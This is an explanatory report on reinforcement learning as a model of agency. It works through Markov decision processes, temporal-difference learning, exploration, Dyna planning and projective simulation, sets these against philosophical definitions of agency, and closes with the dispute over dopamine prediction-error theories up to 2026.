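# Reinforcement learning as a simulation of agency, and what formal models of agents leave out

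## What do reinforcement learning and agency mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) means using the rewards that follow actions to learn which actions to take. Computer scientists use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model how animals and people choose. Agency is a system's capacity to be the source of its own actions and to direct them towards goals or norms of its own. Philosophers and biologists still dispute what makes goals or norms a system's own. People who work on RL routinely call the learner "the agent". This report uses "reinforcement learner" for any system, artificial or living, whose behaviour RL shapes, because the term leaves open whether the system is an agent.

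In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Haas distinguishes several meanings of the term. It can refer to the problem of how a creature gets better at acting by interacting with its surroundings, as a newcomer to London learns her way around with a map and some trial and error. It can also refer to the research programme that studies formal versions of this problem, or to the algorithms that solve them. An animal can face the problem without using any of these algorithms, so evidence that it learns from reward does not by itself show how it learns.

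### The loop and its mathematics

At each step the learner receives an observation and chooses an action. One step later the environment (everything outside the learner) returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number, positive or negative. The learner aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, even where that means accepting less at the next step.

Suppose a blackbird is looking for worms on a lawn. To turn its morning into mathematics, a modeller would usually write down a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an RL task. An MDP lists the possible states and actions and gives, for every pairing of a state with an action, the probability of each next state and reward. Two states will do for the blackbird: the patch of grass beneath it is either fresh or exhausted. It has two actions, dig and fly. Digging in a fresh patch earns a reward of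 2 and exhausts the patch half the time. Digging in an exhausted patch earns 0.5 and leaves it exhausted. Flying costs energy, so its reward is −1, but it always brings the bird to a fresh patch. (Real lawns are less obliging.)

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for what happens next. This assumption fails easily. If worms return to an exhausted patch after an hour, the bird's prospects depend on when it last dug there, so the modeller has to add that time to the state. A plain MDP also assumes that the learner can see the state. A variant, the partially observable MDP, gives the learner only an observation, which is closer to the situation of a bird that sees grass and has to guess whether there are worms beneath it.

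A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well things go from a given moment onwards, and that measure is the return, a discounted sum of rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts. Close to 1, a worm this afternoon counts for almost as much as a worm now. The value of a state under a policy π is the return that the learner can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy:

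vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Each return is the next reward plus the discounted return that follows it, so the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and it makes values computable.

Take two policies for the blackbird, with γ at 0.9. One is to dig whatever the state. From an exhausted patch this earns 0.5 for ever, which comes to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The other is to dig in fresh patches and fly from exhausted ones. Its values have to satisfy two equations at once:

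v(fresh) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × v(fresh) + 0.5 × v(exhausted)]

v(exhausted) = −1 + 0.9 × v(fresh)

The solution gives a value of about 10.7 for a fresh patch and 8.6 for an exhausted one. On exhausted ground, leaving is worth 8.6 and staying is worth 5, so the bird does better to leave, although leaving brings an immediate loss and staying would feed it a little. Lowering γ, the weight on the future, to 0.5 reverses the ranking even though the lawn is unchanged. Leaving is then worth 0.4 and staying is worth 1.

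Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with making coffee. Grinding the beans is hardly rewarding in itself, but it has value because it leads to a cup of coffee. A real blackbird has no table of probabilities for working out values, but a reinforcement learner can use learning rules to estimate them from experience.

The MDP describes a lawn, and the bird appears only as a policy with two entries: dig if fresh, fly if exhausted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the whole field has the same gap, with a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. In the paper's view, a popular algorithm does not fill this gap because it is one instance of the logic that could underlie an agent, not an account of what agents are.

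### A minimal definition of agency

Philosophers who want such an account have mostly started with people who do things for reasons. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, instead looked for the minimum requirements. They reviewed the definitions then current in robotics, artificial intelligence and biology, and found that most relied on words like "action", "goal" and "perception" that themselves needed defining. The definitions all described a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. They drew three conditions for agency from this shared description.

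They call the first individuality. There has to be a system distinct from its surroundings, and the system itself has to make the distinction. A desk, a lamp, a computer and a pen form a "workplace", but only because somebody finds it handy to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off like this, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. (Other researchers doubt that any boundary is free of an observer's choices.)

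Interactional asymmetry, the requirement that the system be the source of its own activity, gave them more trouble. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. But a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work, and gliding towards a target still looks like an action. One might look instead for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it are, for almost the whole descent, physically alike. Their solution is weaker than causation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions under which they interact:

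dS/dt = f(S, E; Q) and dE/dt = g(S, E; Q)

So far the relation is symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The asymmetry arises because the system at certain times changes some of the conditions, p, based on its own state.

Δp = h(S), where p belongs to Q

By moving their muscles, a diver goes from interacting with solid ground to interacting with air. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation. They admit that their account is incomplete, because the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable.

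Agency requires normativity as well as modulation. Normativity is a standard by which the activity succeeds or fails. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body and change how it interacts with the world, but nobody calls them actions, because they lack such a standard. An animal can fail to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The standard must also belong to the system itself, not to an observer judging how well it is doing. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) later generalized the contrast to say that in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

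A system's norms can also be satisfied without the system acting. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need that the kitten's own body sets. The kitten is an individual, but it is not the agent here because the mother does the regulating.

Barandiaran and colleagues then propose that all three properties arise together from a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated. The network needs certain conditions from its environment, and it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help to keep its own processes going. Norms arise from what the network needs in order to last. Living things are the clear case, but the definition does not restrict agency to them, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a self-sustaining web of habits might qualify too.

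### A thermostat, a bacterium and a Go program

The bacterium below is their own example of a full agent. The other two rows apply the same conditions to a household device and a program trained with RL to play the board game Go.

| System | Individuality | Source of its activity | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: makers assemble it and users decide what counts as part of it | Weakly: it switches the heating at a fixed trigger | No: the householder chooses the temperature |
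| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes: its metabolism builds its parts and its membrane | Yes: it changes how its flagella rotate | Yes: sugar sustains it and poisons degrade it |
| Go program | No: engineers and hardware keep it in being | Partly: its moves shape the game, but others start each game | No: designers decide that winning earns reward |

Losing does matter to the Go program during training, since a lost game alters its internal settings, but the alteration depends on a number that the designers chose. If they had rewarded defeat, the same algorithm would have learned to lose, and the program would have kept running just as well. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) later argued similarly that large language models fail on individuality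 and normativity and partly fail on asymmetry. They concede that memory, planning and tools move such a system some way towards being the source of what it does.

These verdicts depend on how strictly the word "own" is read. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate the 2009 definition in four parts, with adaptivity (outputs that respond to inputs) as a condition separate from having goals. They observe that nearly everything qualifies under a loose reading. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal.

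*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes a position between the two. It distinguishes autonomy in means, finding one's own way to a given goal, from autonomy in ends, generating the goal. The weaker kind of agency, "functional agency", comes in degrees and requires a system to change its behaviour when the link between actions and outcomes changes. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because if the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. A reinforcement learner in the same position could learn that the switch now cools the room. The Go program, too, seems best described as having a great deal of autonomy in means and none in ends.

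### Four kinds of agent, and two reasons for using the word

Some of the quarrel over thermostats is verbal. The philosopher Samir Okasha separates four concepts that share the word "agent".

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever is behaving, but if a scientist moves the paw, the rat is not. Hearts and mitochondria qualify. A species does not, because extinction is something that befalls it.
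- An intelligent agent, in the sense used in artificial intelligence, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats pass, as do virtually all organisms.
- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, chooses consistently enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity. The description is silent about psychology, and researchers have tested rats, pigeons and even insects against it.
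- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. People do this. Bacteria do not.

A reinforcement learner is an intelligent agent almost by definition. It is also much like the rational agent of economics, because it is designed to maximize expected return as a rational agent maximizes expected utility. A learner can fit both descriptions without having goals of its own.

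Okasha also asks why anyone would call an organism an agent, given that biology textbooks don't use the word. One of the two motives he finds is to say what is distinctive about organisms. Writers with this motive mean literally that organisms choose, learn and act in a way that organs and ecosystems do not. Okasha thinks the concept of an intelligent agent is closest to what these writers have in mind, but it is too broad, since single cells and the immune system are also flexible and goal-directed. It also leaves out autonomy, which Barandiaran and colleagues put at the centre of their definition.

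Other writers use the language of agency as a heuristic. It can help a biologist to say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she "knows" it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it. The claim is about what evolution has favoured, and the heuristic can work well even if the organism has none of the attributes that the language suggests.

### Prediction, explanation and agency

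An RL description of an organism can also be useful without being true. People often treat three separate questions about RL as one. Does RL predict what an organism does? Does it explain why? Is a system that runs an RL algorithm an agent?

A model predicts the blackbird's behaviour if it correctly forecasts when the bird will leave a patch. A correct forecast doesn't show how the bird decides, because a bird with an inherited rule, such as "leave after two digs without a worm", might take off at nearly the same moments as a bird that estimates values. The model explains the behaviour only if something in the bird plays the role that values play in the model, so that interfering with it would change the bird's choices in the way the model implies. Haas holds that RL both predicts and explains a wide range of findings in neuroscience, psychology and economics, and she assumes that minds like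 ours instantiate it to some degree. She adds that we can drop the idea that the brain runs RL directly and still use it as a framework for thinking about decisions. We can, but we would lose a lot, because a framework of that sort can organise the data and still leave the mechanism unknown.

Even if the explanation succeeds and the blackbird's brain does compute values, we still would not know whether a computer running the same algorithm is an agent. By the 2009 definition, running RL is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. The bacterium is an agent, and it can climb its sugar gradient without learning any values. The Go program is not an agent, even though it learned from reward to beat the best human players.

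## How does a reinforcement learner come to act as if it had goals?

Go programs seem to their opponents to be trying to win, and much smaller programs give the same impression. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes a tic-tac-toe learner that keeps a table of estimates of its chance of winning from each position. The estimate is 1 for won positions, 0 for lost or drawn ones, and initially 0.5 for all others. The learner usually makes the move that leads to the highest estimate. After each such move, it shifts the earlier position's estimate a little towards the later one's. After many games against a short-sighted opponent, it sets traps several moves deep, although it has no model of the opponent and never searches through possible continuations.

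The traps look as if a player planned them. Several mechanisms can produce such behaviour, and each approximates a different feature of agency.

### Foresight from stored values

The tic-tac-toe learner uses a simple form of temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by means of the next one. The general rule also takes account of rewards that arrive along the way:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

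V(Sₜ) is the estimated value of the state the learner has just left, and the arrow means "becomes". The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the learner had expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to the old estimate.

Suppose an animal walks from A to B and from B to some food worth 1, where the trip ends. The discount rate γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0. On the first trip, the step from A to B brings no reward and B has no value yet, so the error is 0 and A's value stays at 0. The step from B to the food brings 1 where the animal expected 0, so the error is 1 and B's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trip, the error for A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and A's value rises by half of that.

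| Trip | Error on leaving A | New value of A | Error on leaving B | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trips, B approaches 1 and A approaches 0.9. At those values the errors are zero, because B equals the reward from the food and A equals B discounted by one step.

Value moves backwards from the food because a place can gain value only from a reward or from a next place that already has some, so B's value has to change before A's can. On a longer path, a place ten steps from the food would keep its value of 0 until the tenth trip.

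Suppose a second path leads from A to an empty clearing with a value of 0. An animal that prefers higher values will turn towards B. There is nothing to eat at B, so an onlooker would say that the animal goes there to get the food further on. The onlooker is right in the sense that the choice depends on what usually comes later, but the animal has stored only a number for B, and that number contains no information about food.

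It may seem odd to correct one guess by another. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains the advantage with a man driving home from work. As he leaves the highway he expects to need another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects to need 10 more. He gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway. A learner that waits for the outcome compares 15 with 23 and, at a learning rate of 0.5, raises its estimate by 4 minutes once the trip is over. A temporal-difference learner compares 15 with 10 + 10 and raises its estimate by 2.5 minutes while it is still behind the truck. It learns sooner, at the price of relying on a later guess that may itself be wrong. (According to Haas, the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals closely follows errors of this kind.)

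### Trying things out

A learner that always takes the action with the highest value can miss better rewards. If the first path that led to food has a value of 0.9 and all the other paths are still at 0, the animal will never find out that one of them leads to something better. It has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse and usually giving up a reward it already knows how to get.

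Sutton and Barto measured the trade-off on 2,000 randomly generated problems. Each offered ten options, and the rewards from each option varied around an average that the learner did not know. Over 1,000 choices, a learner that always took the option with the best record so far ended up with an average reward of about 1 per choice, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best option in only a third of the problems. In the others, the best option had given low rewards on the first tries and the learner never went back to it.

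Choosing at random one time in ten worked much better. A learner that did this usually found the best option but took it at most 91% of the time, because it chose the option it rated best 90% of the time and a tenth of its random choices landed on the best option by chance. A learner that chose at random one time in a hundred improved more slowly but would eventually have done better.

How useful exploration is depends on the environment. If each option's reward never varied, trying each one once would be enough. If the average rewards drift, the learner has to keep checking options it rejected long ago.

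Random choice is a crude substitute for curiosity, because it isn't directed towards what the learner doesn't know. Sutton and Barto also describe a method that needs no random choices. They start every estimate at 5, although the average rewards are around 0. Whichever option the learner picks gives a reward below 5, so the estimate for that option falls and another option looks best. The learner tries all ten options several times before its choices settle. It appears to investigate thoroughly because its initial estimates were far too high.

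### Learning from delayed consequences

A move in Go can decide the game a hundred moves before it ends. When success follows a long series of decisions, it is hard to tell how much credit each one deserves. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described this difficulty as the credit-assignment problem.

One could compare complete policies by their final results and keep the winners. Sutton and Barto point out that this credits everything a winning player did, however little it mattered, and even moves in the policy that never came up in the game. Temporal-difference learning instead credits individual steps. Once B has a value, arriving at B works like an immediate reward for the step that led there, even if the food is still far away.

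Passing value back one place per trip is slow, but eligibility traces make it faster. Each state or action leaves a mark that fades with time, and a prediction error corrects the value of everything still marked, in proportion to the mark's strength. If the mark at A has faded to half by the time the animal finds the food, the first trip raises A's value to 0.25 instead of leaving it at 0. Decades earlier, the psychologist Clark Hull had proposed similar fading traces in animals, which he estimated disappear after 30 to 40 seconds.

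A trace marks whatever came shortly before the reward, whether or not it helped cause the reward, so an irrelevant stumble is marked too. Repetition removes most of this mistaken credit, because the animal also stumbles on trips that end without a reward. A learner can therefore come to choose actions that lead to reward without representing why they do.

### Deliberating with a model

A model-free learner, which chooses actions from stored values, can do everything described so far. A model-based learner also has a model of its environment, which predicts the next state and reward for a given action. It can use this model to plan, which means working out a course of action from predicted consequences before acting.

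Dyna is a simple design for learning from a model. After each real step, the learner picks some situations and actions at random from its past, looks up in the model what followed, and applies its learning rule as though the same thing had just happened again. Sutton and Barto tried this in a maze with 47 positions and a reward only at the goal. All versions took about 1,700 steps on the first run. A learner without planning needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance, while one with 5 imagined steps for each real step needed about 5 runs, and one with 50 needed about 3.

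This happens because value spreads backward from the goal, and it can spread through imagined steps as well as real ones. Halfway through the second run, the learner without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the learner with 50 imagined steps had learned which way to go in a large part of the maze.

A model can also mislead a learner. In a different maze, Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, but the Dyna learner never switched to it. Its model contained no shortcut, so further planning only reinforced the old route. Sutton and Barto solved the problem by giving imagined actions a bonus that grew with the square root of the time since the learner had last tried them in the real maze. With the bonus, the learner retested its old assumptions and found the shortcut. They call this "computational curiosity". The phrase fits better here than it would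 for random choice, because the bonus sends the learner to the places where its knowledge is most out of date.

### When the food loses its worth

Dyna uses its model to improve a table of values. A learner can also use its model when choosing an action, and it then responds very differently to a change in reward.

Sutton and Barto imagine a rat in a maze with two turns to make, each left or right. The four routes end in boxes with different amounts of reward:

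| First turn | Second turn | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Left | Right | 4 |
| Right | Left | 2 |
| Right | Right | 3 |

After enough training, a model-free and a model-based learner both go left and then right, to the box with a reward of 4. Suppose someone then places the rat directly in that box, where it finds a reward of only 1. It has not walked through the maze, so it has had no chance to connect the smaller reward with any turn.

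The model-based learner stores which turns lead to the box and what the box now contains. It compares the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and goes right twice on its next trip.

The model-free learner has only a value for each turn, and its visit to the box has changed none of them. At the first junction, left is still valued at 4 and right at 3, so it goes left. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and each update moves a turn's value towards the best value available afterwards. The first disappointing trip lowers the value of the second turn from 4 to 2.5 but leaves the first at 4. The second trip lowers the first turn to 3.25 and the second to 1.75. The learner still goes left on the third trip, because 3.25 is more than the 3 for going right. That trip lowers the first turn to 2.5, so the learner goes right on the fourth.

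Psychologists make a food unattractive to animals for the same purpose, to tell habits from what they call goal-directed behaviour. Before the change, the two learners behave identically, and an observer would say that both want what is in the best box. But only the model-based learner's choice depends on what the box contains. If having a goal means representing an outcome and acting to bring it about, the model-based learner comes much closer to having one than the model-free learner does. Even so, the reward, not the learner, determines what the contents of the box are worth in both cases.

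Model-free choice takes less computation, because the learner looks up a number instead of comparing routes. It also avoids errors that come from an inaccurate model. A system can use both methods.

### A walk through memory

In *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, the physicists Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011) set out to model what happens inside an agent between perceiving and acting. They were interested in creatures that can "think for a while" before acting, which requires calling up memories without immediately acting on them. Their model, projective simulation, is a form of RL in which memory is a network of "clips", small pieces of remembered or invented experience such as the sight of an arrow or a movement to the left. A percept (whatever the learner has just sensed) excites a clip, and the excitation hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that stands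 for an action, which the learner then carries out.

Each link between clips has a weight, h. The chance of hopping from a percept s to an action a is the weight of that link divided by the total weight of all links that leave s:

p(a | s) = h(s, a) / [sum of h(s, a′) over all actions a′]

To show how such a network learns, Briegel and De las Cuevas invented the invasion game. A robot defends a row of doors against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows a symbol, such as an arrow, that indicates which way it will go. The robot can tell the symbols apart, but their meanings aren't programmed into it. Whenever it moves to the correct door and blocks the attack, it receives a reward of 1, which adds 1 to the weight of the link it just used.

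Suppose the attacker shows a left arrow and the robot can move left, which blocks the attack and earns a reward, or right. The links to both moves start with a weight of 1, so the chance of moving left is 1/2. After one reward the weights are 2 and 1, and the chance is 2/3. After another they are 3 and 1, and the chance is 3/4. After n rewards the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1. A wrong move changes neither weight, so moving right becomes rare only because the weight for moving left grows.

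If the attacker then reverses the meaning of its symbols, a good memory slows the robot's relearning. After a hundred rewards the weights are 101 and 1, so the robot makes the newly correct move only once in 102 tries. Briegel and De las Cuevas therefore added forgetting, which at each step moves every weight a fraction f of the way back to 1. With f at 0.1, a robot that saw only this arrow would have a weight of about 10 on the rewarded link. It would never get much beyond 91% correct, but immediately after a reversal it would make the right move about 9% of the time. In their simulations, too, more forgetful robots reached a lower peak and adapted faster.

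So far the network does little more than choose a response at random according to its weights. Briegel and De las Cuevas come closer to deliberation with what they call reflection. Each link carries a tag that records whether its last use brought a reward. If the random walk ends at an action without a favourable tag, the robot does not act but starts the walk again, up to a maximum of R walks. If each walk has a chance p of reaching a response with a favourable tag, the robot's overall chance of giving that response is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. After a single reward p is 2/3, and allowing two walks raises the chance of a correct block to 8/9 without any further experience. Briegel and De las Cuevas compared reflection with Dyna in the invasion game and found that both speeded up learning by similar amounts. Reflection also raised the robot's best achievable score without altering any weights.

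Longer walks let the robot use resemblances. After training with red arrows, the robot meets a blue one. If the network links clips of the same shape, the walk can move from the blue arrow to the red one and then to the response the robot has already learned. The robot then learns to respond to blue arrows faster than one starting from scratch. But if these links grow too strong, the walk jumps back and forth between similar clips, and the robot reaches the door too late.

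The network can also grow. Suppose a robot trained to move in four directions meets an attacker that moves diagonally, up and to the right. Moving up or moving right earns a reward of 1, and doing both at once would earn 4, but the robot has no clip for the combined move. Once the links to both action clips are strong enough, a rule merges them into a new clip, and the robot can then move diagonally. The designers still limit what the robot can invent, since they wrote the merging rule and the robot already had a motor for each direction.

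The original version of projective simulation strengthens only the links the learner used in the current round, so it cannot learn from late rewards. *Projective simulation with generalization* (2015) describes a remedy called glow, which works much like an eligibility trace. Each link glows after use, the glow fades step by step, and a later reward strengthens the link in proportion to the glow that remains. If glow halves at every step, a link used two steps before the rewarded one gets a quarter of the full increase.

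Even with glow, the standard version is not guaranteed to find the best policy in every MDP. Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* that a modified version finds it in a large class of tasks that end, such as card games and mazes. In their version, suitably rescaled weights become estimates of each action's value. They add that projective simulation was meant for a wider range of environments, including ones that change or that the learner sees only in part.

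*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) calls the random walk "deliberation" and stresses that it is traceable. One can follow the route from percept to action, which is much harder in a large neural network. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) treats each route as a "deliberation path", whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its hops. If the walk goes from the blue arrow to the red one with probability 0.4, and from there to "move left" with probability 0.75, the whole route has probability 0.3.

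The basic model does less than the name "simulation" suggests, though. In the simplest invasion game the walk is a single hop, and no clip represents what will happen after the robot moves. A Dyna learner, by contrast, predicts the next state. Briegel and De las Cuevas call their random walk "much more primitive" than such planning, and they see this as an advantage, because a physical process in a body could carry out random hops without a separate computation. The basic model does capture the delay between perceiving and acting, and the influence of the learner's history on what happens during that delay. The philosopher Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, bases an argument about control on that history.

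Researchers have since used projective simulation for robots and for models of animal behaviour. *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023) applied it to a forager that searches alone. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, put 50 such foragers into a simulated square with 100 food sites. At each step a forager either continues straight or turns in a random direction. It cannot see food, only whether there are other foragers in a narrow cone ahead of it and whether any of them has recently found some. Each forager learns separately and receives a reward of 1 for every site it finds, but no reward for staying near others.

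When the foragers could see only a short way, they searched much as a solitary forager would. Once Muñoz-Gil and colleagues extended their range of vision past a threshold, the foragers switched to a policy of changing direction until they saw a successful neighbour, then heading straight for it. They also gathered in clusters. This happened most readily when a site that one forager had emptied still held food for the others, whereas clusters formed only at longer ranges of vision if a find emptied the site for everyone.

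The reward counts only food, so the foragers do not cluster out of a liking for one another's company. An observer who saw the clusters might well conclude that they did, which would be a reasonable guess about sheep.

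## How well do these models match the behaviour of living things?

The simulated foragers learned from food alone because their programmers defined the reward that way. Nobody has specified a reward for a living animal such as a sheep. Researchers can observe only its behaviour and brain activity, and must infer which learning rule, if any, produces them. RL became a serious theory of brains in the 1990s, when researchers found that the activity of dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain resembled the reward prediction error used in RL algorithms.

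### Bursts, dips and prediction errors

Dopamine neurons are midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain areas involved in motivation and action. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they responded to the light instead of the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light.

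Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, nothing predicts the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now comes at the light. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice is missing, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

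The match depended on an extra assumption. A learner with only a single value for the light cannot predict when the juice is due, so Schultz and colleagues treated each moment after the light as a separate state with its own value, forming a chain of time steps from the light to the juice. They admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of a stimulus over such a period. Much of the later dispute is about this chain.

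Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. One test of this used an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light delivered into the brain, to make rats' dopamine neurons fire when a fully expected reward arrived. With this artificial burst, the rats did learn about the added cue.

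So a burst can cause learning, but it is less clear what the animal learns from it. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, ran three experiments in which they triggered bursts while rats were learning which events follow which. A model-free error should have added value to whatever cue came before the burst, but the cues gained no value. Instead, the rats associated the cues with the particular events that came next, even when those events had no value. This is closer to learning what is in the box at the end of a maze than to learning a value for the turn that leads there.

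### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the prediction-error account of the dopamine signal they measured. They proposed a model called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), in which an animal looks back in memory, when something important happens, for what came before it.

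Suppose that in one session a mouse hears 100 tones and receives 50 drops of sugar water, 40 of them just after a tone. A learner that looks forward finds that 40 of 100 tones led to sugar, so it puts the chance of sugar after a tone at 0.4. A learner that looks backward finds that a tone came before 40 of 50 drops, which is 0.8. It can turn this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

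There were half as many drops as tones, so the forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two learners make the same forecast and could behave identically, although they have stored different numbers. If the sugar then stops while the tones continue, both forecasts fall to 0, but the backward learner's stored number stays at 0.8 because it changes only when a reward arrives.

In simulations, ANCCR reproduced many of the classic findings behind the prediction-error theory, including blocking and the effects of a reward's size and probability. Jeong and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had not distinguished between the two theories. They designed eleven tests to do so, and measured dopamine release in mice in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where they thought the evidence for prediction errors was strongest.

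In the simplest test, mice new to any experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at the beginning and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow because they were slow to learn that sugar is good.

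In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. A more distant reward should be worth less, which should weaken the response to the tone. The mice adjusted the timing of their licks, but the dopamine response did not change significantly. In the last test, the researchers gave two cues before the reward and suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. Their TD model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned.

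Jeong and colleagues counted all eleven tests in favour of ANCCR. They also conceded that TD learning might fit their data with some other choice of states. They argued that TD learning cannot currently be refuted, because theorists can choose the states freely.

### A reply from the defenders

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) accepted that the choice of states is crucial and based their defence on it. They trained mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water three times out of four. Other trials had no odour and no water. They then gave one group extra water without warning on these empty trials. A second group got the same amount of extra water, but a different odour signalled it.

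Mice in the first group began to lick less after odour A, while mice in the second group licked as much as before. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups, but much less when an odour signalled the extra water.

The usual measure of contingency is the chance of water with A minus the chance without it. This cannot explain the difference between the groups, since it fell from 0.75 (0.75 − 0) to 0.25 (0.75 − 0.5) in both. ANCCR has a similar weakness, because it compares a cue with average rates, which barely differed between the groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's parameters, and none reproduced the result.

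TD learning can explain it because the error at A is the value just after the odour minus the value of waiting just before it. If water may arrive at any moment, waiting becomes more valuable. Suppose A is worth 0.7 and the value of waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The error at A then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though A still predicts the same amount of water. When an odour announces the extra water, the water is always a few seconds further off, so the value of waiting rises less.

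This explanation works only if the model has the right states. The 1997 chain ends at the reward and has no states for the wait between trials, so it predicts no change in either group. A chain that continues through the wait with perfect timing predicts the same fall in both groups. In the version that worked best, the mouse increasingly suspects that the next trial is about to start.

One could object that Qian and colleagues designed the states already knowing the results they had to explain. They partly met this objection by training small neural networks that received only the odours and the water and learned from TD errors. The networks developed similar internal states by themselves. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, presented the findings as reaffirming TD learning.

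### The dispute in 2026

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) reports a result that is hard for standard TD models to explain. The researchers taught mice that a short tone meant sugar water, varied only the time between trials, and counted how many trials it took before a mouse began to lick at the tone.

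| Time between trials | Trials before learning | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The total time mice need to learn hardly changes as the interval between trials increases from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. A mouse given a tenth as many trials in an hour and a half learns just as much. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials at the one-minute interval and after 3.6 at the ten-minute interval. The rule failed at the one-hour interval, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

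Burke and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Giving mice only six trials a day, one minute apart, did not speed up learning per trial, so the advantage did not come from having fewer rewards in a day. Leaving these mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up learning either.

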